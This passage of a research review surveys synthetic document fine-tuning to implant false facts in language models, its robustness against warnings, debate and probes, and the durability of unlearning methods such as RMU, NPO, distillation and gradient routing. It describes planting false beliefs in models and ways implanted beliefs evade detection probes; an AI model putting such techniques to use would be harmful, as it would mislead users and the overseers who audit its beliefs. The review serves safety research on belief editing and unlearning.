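Before training, the team puts the same short tag at the top of every document and mixes in 40,000 ordinary web texts. The team leaves the tag out of the error calculation, so the model learns what follows the tag without learning to write the tag itself. The tag and the web texts both discourage the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. The team then trains Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, to predict the documents token by token, as in pretraining. They use LoRA at rank 64 and implant one fact at a time.

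### Belief depth

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything, so Slocum and colleagues measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. "Belief" here means acting as though a claim were true. Belief depth has three parts.

*Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. The team asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

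*Robustness* is whether the claim withstands scrutiny. The team tested this with the four-turn debate and the warning about false training. They also showed the model a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with it, and they made models reason longer before answering.

The third part is *similarity of internal representations*. The team measured it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether an airline is a company. An implant passed only if the probe labeled the false claim true and the original fact false.

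The team also trained a stricter, adversarial probe on examples of implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not edited. They trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed merely by recognizing which topics had been part of the synthetic training.

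### What held and what gave way

The main experiments compared document training with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts on 24 false facts, grouped into four classes by plausibility. A judge model classified each answer by which version of the facts it matched. The team dropped ambiguous answers, so the scores are shares of the remaining answers.

Prompting and document training did well on generality, except with the most implausible facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the document-trained model built in this effect and cited its fictional discoverer. The AlphaEdit model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but not the invented finding. Models trained on English documents also expressed the false beliefs in Spanish,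 Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The fact implanted by document training held up better than the prompted one when the model was warned that its training had included something false. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In the implanted version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. After this warning, the document-trained model still reported that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result.

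| Class of fact | Example of a false claim | Document-trained belief under scrutiny | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually held | Missed every one |
| Recent, but within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Identified as false |
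| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some gave way | Identified as false |

Success in the top row is weaker evidence for document training than it seems, because the unedited model often already gave those claims a fair probability. Across all 24 facts, the probability the original model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions predicted how well document training would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. A developer could measure this probability before obtaining any documents.

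Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning, to as many as 1,200 tokens, after which it began repeating itself. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it acknowledged that baking cakes at 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F, a claim the team classes as egregious. They note that models may not have been trained to use long reasoning to question what they already believe. The reasoning was also short by the standards of current reasoning models.

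Contrary evidence weakened belief in the implanted fact much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. An unedited model was about as easy to sway when the same search returned the false account, so the weakness is not specific to implanted facts. Still, an agent with a browser could lose an implanted belief in one search, with no change to its weights.

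The probe results are harder to interpret. Standard probes classified most claims from both prompting and document training as true, even though the model abandoned prompted claims in debate, so passing that test is weak evidence of robustness. The adversarial probe may have detected something other than disbelief. It relied partly on a feature for things being normal, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does.

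Another way of reading activations supports the idea that document training changes how the model represents the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* translated the middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In document-trained models, these terms appeared for other false claims but not for the claim the model had learned, so by this measure the change was narrow.

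### A second account of shallow edits

AlphaEdit's poor results come from one team's attempt to use it on complicated facts. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the simple edits that the method was designed for, and most worked perfectly on an ordinary prompt. They call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before it. In their example, an editor uses ROME to make a model name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden. The edit works until someone puts "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the prompt.

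The tests used three kinds of opening text: the Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing the old answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the Wikipedia summary, in percent. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

| Editor | Edits working on the plain prompt | Neighboring facts preserved | Old answer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98 | 48 | 35 |
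| Fine-tuning | 100 | 52 | 49 |
| ROME | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 86 | 53 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 89 | 73 |
| PMET | 95 | 90 | 70 |

The editors that best preserved neighboring facts were also the most likely to revert to the old answer. The pattern was similar when the opening text repeated the old answer, but it nearly disappeared with questions, where every editor reverted between 29% and 40% of the time. A connection makes sense because a narrow edit may not cover the same prompt when a paragraph about Joe Biden comes before it. Less precise editors may have suppressed the old answer across more inputs, along with much else.

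We can't use these figures to estimate how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases that had already shown the effect. The figures are more useful for comparing editing methods.

The mechanism fits the earlier evidence that layers above an edit can undo it. Xie and colleagues used the activations at each layer to estimate which answer the model was closer to giving. The opening text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token, mainly in layers 5 to 15. In later layers, certain attention heads, which move information between positions, carried the old answer to the position where the model makes its prediction. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, so they leave those heads unchanged. Some of this may be copying, though, since the opening text supplies the old answer.

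### Whether the comparison with surgical editing is fair

AlphaEdit takes instructions of the form "subject, old object, new object", but a universe context is a story, so Slocum and colleagues split each story into single-sentence claims and had a model rewrite every claim in that form. Short claims, such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%", lost their connection to the rest of the story. Longer claims put extra context into the activations that AlphaEdit uses to identify the subject, which made the edit less precise. Writing more versions of each claim didn't consistently help.

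The implementation may also have handicapped AlphaEdit. The paper's appendix describes an update to the up-projection in a single layer, the first of the two matrices in an MLP, but locate-then-edit methods normally update the second. The description may be wrong, but if it is accurate, the paper tested an unusual version of AlphaEdit.

The comparison is fair for someone who wants a model to accept a whole story, since AlphaEdit can't express one well. But it is weak evidence that precise changes are fragile. The edits often implanted one aspect of a story and missed the rest, and they scored badly before anyone applied pressure, so the results can't show how quickly an established belief wears off. The experiments of Xie and colleagues are better evidence of fragility because their edits worked to begin with.

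Comparisons between versions of document training are more informative because they change one factor at a time. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on the generality tests, which measure whether the model uses the claim rather than just stating it. The experiment does not show that diversity also makes a belief more resistant to debate or later training, as the conjecture assumes.

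The number of directions in the weight update mattered less. Rank-1 LoRA did much worse than rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but ten passes restored strong belief. AlphaEdit's update can have as many directions as there are claims to insert, so its rank in the one matrix it edits may well have been higher than the rank-1 adapter's in any matrix. The rank-1 result suggests that varied data can produce a deep belief through a small weight change if training goes on long enough. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a belief is deep because the weight change behind it is large.

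Revising the documents to agree with the universe context and state its claims directly also helped. Making the sources look more or less credible had little effect. Even a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instill a falsehood weakened belief only in the egregious facts. The only change that prevented belief in any of the facts was replacing the documents with conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. The team suspects that the model then associates what it learns with role-play, so its ordinary answers don't change.

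### What document training costs

The technique needs far more data than an edit. Belief typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Egregious facts needed more, such as the claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. With the length of training fixed, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in that claim from 80% to 50%.

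The model can also bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained this way could mention Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in health policy. The tag and the web texts greatly reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. Training on fewer documents also reduces them, but it weakens the model's belief in the fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar trade-off inside the model. Using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduced the bias toward the implanted topic, but also affected how well the model learned the fact.

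The damage can extend to subjects that the documents never mention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of it, called *reality drift*, in which a model starts to treat fictional things as real. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on documents that teach a hidden behavior, such as favoring animal welfare, and describe invented companies and products. Afterward, the model's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. Its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

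These models were trained without the masked tag. Adding the tag lowered belief in well-known fictional entities from 52% to 26%, but it also weakened the trained behavior by about 13 points out of 100, so the narrower scope came partly from a weaker effect.

Training an earlier version of the model reduces reality drift about as much as the tag does. In a method called grafting, Nutter and colleagues train a version of the model that has had no chat training on the documents, then add the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. The table gives their averages for five false claims in Qwen3-14B, on scales of 0 to 100. "Decisiveness" measures how consistently a model prefers one option to another, and falls toward zero as the model's choices become random.

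| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| Documents applied to the chat model | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| The same, at an earlier checkpoint | 84 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Grafting | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

The earlier checkpoint is the fair comparison because its belief is about as strong as the grafted model's. Grafting produced a belief nearly as strong with hardly any loss of ability, so most of the damage came from training the finished chat model directly rather than from using many documents. The measured loss also depends on the test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that document training left Qwen3-8B's scores on three standard benchmarks intact, but the model could no longer tell real things from invented ones.

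### Whether the beliefs survive later training

Slocum and colleagues did not change the model's weights in any of their robustness tests. This means they did not test whether an implanted fact survives later fine-tuning on something else, which removed many edits in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Nutter and colleagues came closest to a retraining test. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents mixed with web text, and then on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. For comparison, they took a model that had received the same later training without the documents, and then added the weight change from the first model's document training.

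Whether the documents came before or after the other training, belief that their invented companies and products were real reached 94% or 95%, compared with 53% in a model that never saw the documents. Later training therefore seems to have left this belief intact. The side effects did depend on the order. When the documents came first, belief in unrelated made-up things ended only 5 points above the control. When they came last, the model kept about two-thirds of the reality drift that ordinary document training causes. Later training also seems to have weakened the animal-welfare behavior, which scored 46 with the documents first and 72 with them last, against 29 for the control. Values taught through documents may therefore fade more readily than beliefs about what exists.

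This result is encouraging for the durability of diffuse training, but the invented company contradicted nothing the model knew, whereas a false cake temperature conflicts with the real recipes from pretraining. The experiment also covered only one theme and changed all the weights, while Slocum and colleagues used LoRA. Nobody appears to have taught the same simple fact to one model with AlphaEdit and to another with documents, checked that both used it equally well, and then given both the same unrelated fine-tuning.

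## Removing knowledge, and why it comes back

Researchers routinely retrain models to test whether removed knowledge comes back, though they have rarely run the same test on implanted beliefs. They test removal this way because an unlearning method has to withstand people who want to recover the knowledge. For example, someone could download an open model whose knowledge of dangerous viruses has been removed, then fine-tune it. After the standard unlearning methods, a little fine-tuning usually restores most of what the model lost. Methods that hold up better tend to change far more of the model, as the conjecture predicts. The most interesting exception deletes only a few percent of the model's parts, but its developers have to prepare for the deletion throughout training.

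### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training raises π(y|x), the probability that a model produces the text y after the prompt x. *Gradient ascent* lowers that probability for texts in the forget set. On its own it can damage everything else, so people usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. The combination, *gradient difference*, minimizes

L = E_forget[log π(y|x)] − α E_retain[log π(y|x)]

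where E_forget and E_retain are averages over the two sets and α sets how much the retain set counts. The trouble is that the forget term has no lower limit. Pushing an answer from one chance in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as pushing it from certainty to one in a thousand, so training carries on long after the answer has gone and can wreck the model.

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, puts a floor under the loss. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are π₀, and its forget term is

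L = (2/β) E_forget[log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)]

If r is the ratio π/π₀, each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when the model and the copy agree, and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. When the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the factor is 0.02 with β = 1 but 0.77 with β = 0.1, so a small β makes the method behave much like gradient ascent.

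*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, acts on activations instead of answers. It takes one layer and a fixed random direction u, and minimizes

L = E_forget‖h − cu‖² + α E_retain‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the layer's activation vector, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, and c is a constant. Training drives the activations for every forget-set text toward the same meaningless vector and holds the activations for other texts where they were. Because the loss depends on the activations at one layer, training can alter only that layer and the ones below it. The layers above, which would have turned those activations into an answer, stay exactly as they were.

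Nathaniel Li and colleagues published RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and hacking, used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25%. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues applied all three methods to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The table gives the results in percent. A drop in the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, indicates collateral damage.

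| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 42.7 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 29.2 | 25.7 | 45.3 |
| NPO | 51.2 | 33.8 | 54.2 |
| RMU | 30.8 | 27.2 | 53.9 |

Gradient difference and RMU both bring the model's accuracy on the targeted knowledge close to random guessing, but RMU lowers its general-knowledge score by about 5 points and gradient difference lowers it by more than 13. NPO leaves much of the biology knowledge in place.

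In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that RMU is as precise as these scores suggest, and that the knowledge is gone. In their account, the random target fills the model's activations with noise that makes the knowledge harder for the model to access. They tried a variant that adds a chosen vector to the activations on forget-set texts, which cover biology and hacking, and found that a meaningful vector works about as well as a random one. With a vector that points toward positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. But the model also became much worse at recognizing negative movie reviews, labeling 44% of them correctly, compared with 82.5% before. With a random vector, it still labeled 77% correctly, perhaps because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to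 the direction of any given concept.

### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

When a model stops giving an answer, it may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define loss strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the model would have learned slightly different weights, and complete unlearning should erase that difference, so that nobody could work out the year from the weights. In symbols,

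I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a split test, which Xiao and colleagues later adopted. The tester retrains the model on one part of the forgotten facts, T, and tests it on an unrelated part, V. If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, learning to answer the questions in T may undo that tendency for V as well.

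Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts, four for retraining and one for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. To measure recovery, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test group after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

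Two checks support the test. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored only 31% on V after training on T, little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger also taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the upper half, so the knowledge must have remained. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining restored it to 83%.

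Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some of them might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into unrelated pieces. And the result depends on how the model learned the facts. For birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning, recovery remained high after RMU but was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so those two methods had nearly erased the birthdays. Wen and Zhang similarly found that recently added facts were much easier to lose than original ones. An unlearning method tested only on recently added facts will look more durable than it is.

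Newer results still show RMU failing. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points of WMDP accuracy in a Llama 3.1 8B model unlearned with RMU, and 30 points in one unlearned with an adaptive version of the method. Some other unlearned models regained very little, but only because unlearning had ruined them for general use. A relearning score therefore means little without a measure of the model's remaining general ability.

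The retraining data matters too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can look robust after retraining on retain-set data alone, but recover most of the forgotten content when the data includes some of the forget set. A fair test should also compare methods that forgot equally well before retraining. Xiao and colleagues did this for their own method, which targets less widely shared representations, and the model still recovered less of the forgotten content than with other methods.

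### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that retraining a model on the retain set alone can bring back the removed knowledge, even though that set contains nothing the model was supposed to forget. They worked with small image classifiers, which made it practical to use the ideal solution of training a new model without the forget set. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognizes a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that picture.

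The model trained without these pictures recognized just under half of them, and further training on the retain set did not change that. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy to about the same level. Fine-tuning those unlearned models on the retain set raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, although they had not seen the forgotten pictures again, so some information about the pictures must have remained in the weights.

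Siddiqui and colleagues propose that what matters is how far unlearning moves the model in *weight space*, where each weight is a coordinate and a whole model is a point. The distance is

D = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖₂

the square root of the sum of squared changes in the weights. Methods that were easy to reverse had barely moved the model. Those that used a penalty to shrink the weights had moved it farther and resisted better. The team also blended each unlearned model with the original in different proportions. With the reversible methods, every blend worked well, as if the two models lay in the same valley. Between the original and the model trained from scratch there was a barrier, where the blends performed badly.

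They then built methods around this idea. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original model. Knowledge removed by either method was much harder to recover than with earlier methods. A third method created the highest barrier between the two models but moved the weights less, and the knowledge it removed was easier to recover. Distance therefore seems to predict durability better than the barrier does.

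Adding noise to every weight is about as imprecise as an intervention can be, so this is almost a pure example of the conjecture. As expected, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a basic tension between resistance and accuracy, but their results can't show that distance itself provides the protection. Moving every weight far enough will eventually disturb the ones that store the forgotten pictures, and a more targeted change might disturb them while moving less. *Distance Is Not Enough* disputes the hypothesis for language models, but its evidence is best discussed with the more selective methods.

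### Spreading each update across a matrix

Choi and colleagues change how an unlearning method moves the weights and leave its loss function alone. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the change to each weight separately. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix W and η is the step size, a simplified AdamW step is

W ← W − η sign(G)

which moves every entry by the same amount, up or down. A *spectral update* treats the matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, and then drops the strengths:

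W ← W − η UVᵀ

Suppose the gradient's strengths in three directions are 10, 1 and 0.1. A plain gradient step would move the matrix 100 times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest, while a spectral update moves it equally far along all three. Computing the spectral update exactly is too slow for a large model, so Choi and colleagues tested three existing optimizers that approximate it. SOAP, the closest approximation, generally gave the best results.

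Spectral updates reduced collateral damage. On Zephyr-7B, gradient difference with SOAP lowered the biology score to 27.9%, slightly below the 29.2% in the table above, and left MMLU at 50.8% instead of 45.3%. MMLU improved by only about one or two points for RMU and NPO, though NPO also removed considerably more of the targeted knowledge.

With all three loss functions, spectral updates also made the knowledge harder to recover. Choi and colleagues tested this by retraining each unlearned model on a random tenth of its forget set and measuring how short an opening it needed to complete a forgotten answer. The difference was large for RMU, where forgotten answers came back strongly in the model unlearned with ordinary updates. The model unlearned with NPO and spectral updates stayed close to one that had never trained on the forget set.

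With RMU, spectral updates moved the activations for forget-set texts farther than AdamW did, but moved those for retain-set texts about as much. The change was both more selective and more durable, which favors the rival idea over the conjecture. Spectral updates give the gradient's weaker directions a larger share of the change, which may matter because Sondej and colleagues found content peculiar to the forget set in weak directions. However, the relearning test used facts about fictional authors that the model had learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods could remove such facts quite thoroughly without spectral updates.

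### Copying the behavior into another network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that unlearning can fail even when a model behaves almost exactly as though it had never learned the material. They trained a 100-million-weight model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment, in which a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same outcome.

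A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before relearning, so testing their answers could not have shown which one would relearn Korean fastest.

This suggests a remedy based on *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a new network. The student learned to behave like the suppressed model without acquiring the hidden skill. Its robustness depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden problems, and its student was less robust than those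 of better teachers.

Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partway. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is the random noise that would normally initialize a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual scale. Distillation then repairs the damage. In the Korean experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with α, and so did the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

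Results were weaker on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. With a milder setting, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation into a new network has the largest possible footprint, since every weight is new, but the scope of the change can be narrow because the student copies a teacher that differs from the original only on the forget set. The removal's durability fits the distance hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that the new network never contained the knowledge.

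### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the need to remove knowledge later, and researchers judge other methods against it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list first flags documents that might concern dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents pass without further checks. A small language model trained as a classifier can then clear the harmless documents among those flagged. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

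The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. This selects text imprecisely, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The classifier is also imprecise. When it is tuned to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

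Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. For the same reason, part of the recovery in other relearning experiments may be recovered test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version.

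The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on them. The team compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that trains LoRA adapters to scramble activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking worked about as well at first, but the same Wikipedia training quickly undid it.

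A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages at once. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology documents, aiming to teach them false beliefs rather than just leave them ignorant. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that rewriting documents one by one never produced a coherent false account, the problem that Slocum and colleagues' universe contexts were meant to solve.

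### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering works only if the filter finds the dangerous documents. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that can work with less complete labels. The model trains on everything, but documents labeled as dangerous update only a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part.

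The technique changes only the backward pass, in which training works out how to adjust each weight. If a is an activation and m is a mask set to 1 or 0 for each document, the network passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value the same but prevents any learning signal from flowing back through it. The model's predictions don't change, but the developer controls which parts learn from which text.

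Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. When they labeled only some of those stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 stories from the forget set. They attribute this to *absorption*. Once the reserved part of the network has learned about forests from labeled stories, it also helps predict the unlabeled ones, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn about forests. When they labeled all the forest stories, filtering was the most robust method, and routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for the damage routing did to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text routed.

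The method was less precise in a test on a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 dimensions in each of eight layers. Deleting those dimensions hurt the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of biology papers. After a brief repair and retraining on two of the papers, perplexity was about 20% higher than before the deletion on the biology papers and 3% higher on ordinary text, so the removal was selective but modest.

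*Selective gradient masking*, a successor method from Shilov and colleagues, blocks updates to the weights instead of the signal passing through the activations. It leaks less knowledge into the rest of the network and disturbs training less. They also switch off the reserved part on text labeled as safe, so the model learns to work without it. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each layer, or about 3%. Leakage from unlabeled Spanish text fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

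They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The table shows how much biology text each version had to train on before it predicted biology text as well as a normally trained model.

| Method | Biology text needed, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| RMU after normal training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 |
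| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

Masking was as durable as the stricter filter, and at any given level of general ability it removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It slowed training by 6%. The models are tiny by current standards, and a leak too small to matter in them might matter in a model that learns more from each document.

Even so, this is strong evidence that a deletion with a small footprint doesn't have to be fragile. In contrast, Michelle Lo and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary models relearn a concept very quickly after someone deletes the neurons that seem to hold it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this is because it's hard to find exactly the right parts of a finished model, a problem that routing avoids by setting in advance where the knowledge will go.

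## Removing knowledge more selectively so that it stays removed

Gradient routing can't help with a model that is already trained. For such models, several research groups have tried to stop unlearning methods from changing the directions or weights that the model uses to process ordinary text. The best of these methods do less collateral damage than RMU or gradient difference, and the removed knowledge comes back more slowly. These results are the main evidence against the conjecture.

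### Filtering each update

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, two of the three researchers behind RepSelect, started by calculating the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They then compared it with the updates for other sentences using cosine similarity, which is 100% for updates that point the same way and 0% for perpendicular ones.

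The update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France was too broad, because it had a similarity of 84% to the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and would also unlearn much of that fact. A model can make "Paris" less likely in many ways, such as forgetting what "capital" means, and most of them have little to do with France. The update was also too narrow, since its similarity to the update for the Paris fact in Portuguese was only 4%.

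CIR removes the shared part before it changes any weights. For each MLP matrix, it collects the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output. It finds the average activation, scaled to length one as m, and the directions v₁ to vₖ along which activations vary most, known as *principal components*. It then computes

a′ = a − (a·m)m

a″ = a′ − Σᵢ (a′·vᵢ)vᵢ

and filters the gradients in the same way. The update is the product of the two filtered vectors. To take an invented example, suppose the activation for the French sentence is (5, 1, 0) and for the Spanish one (5, 0, 1), where the first number represents "a question about capitals". Their cosine similarity is 96%. Without the first number it is zero, and an update for France no longer affects Spain.

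Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, but any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They found these directions in the forget set, assuming that whatever many of its texts share is not specific to any one fact. They also introduced a loss called *MLP breaking*, which pushes each MLP's output away from its original direction until the two are perpendicular.

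Sondej and Yang's most direct evidence for a link between precision and durability comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning test. Forgetting survived the test if it occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, while later forgetting was usually reversible. This may explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed up to 5% damage, found that so little of the removal lasted. Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it may differ in other models.

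### Why changes in common directions come back first

Xiao and colleagues offer a formula for this pattern. Let σ² be the variance of the model's activations along some direction on the forget set, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. The share of the unlearning change along that direction that retraining reverses is approximately

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Retraining changes weights in proportion to the activations that reach them, so it acts quickly along directions where activations vary a lot. The table shows the formula's results for illustrative values: one large and one small σ, with c = 0.01.

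| Retraining steps | Recovery with σ = 3 | Recovery with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

The strong direction recovers half its change in about 8 steps, and the weak one in about 6,900. These times differ by a factor of 900, the square of the ratio between the two values of σ.

By this formula, avoiding strong directions only delays recovery. Xiao and colleagues also argue that some of the change might never be reversed. The weak directions hold content specific to individual texts, so when someone retrains the model on related facts, the updates from different texts mostly cancel out. This protection should be weaker if the retraining data contains the removed facts.

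The derivation assumes that activations respond linearly to weight changes and that the retraining data has the same strong directions as the forget set. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, but measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit the prediction. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest directions and much less along weak ones. Xiao and colleagues saw this pattern with every unlearning loss they tried, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

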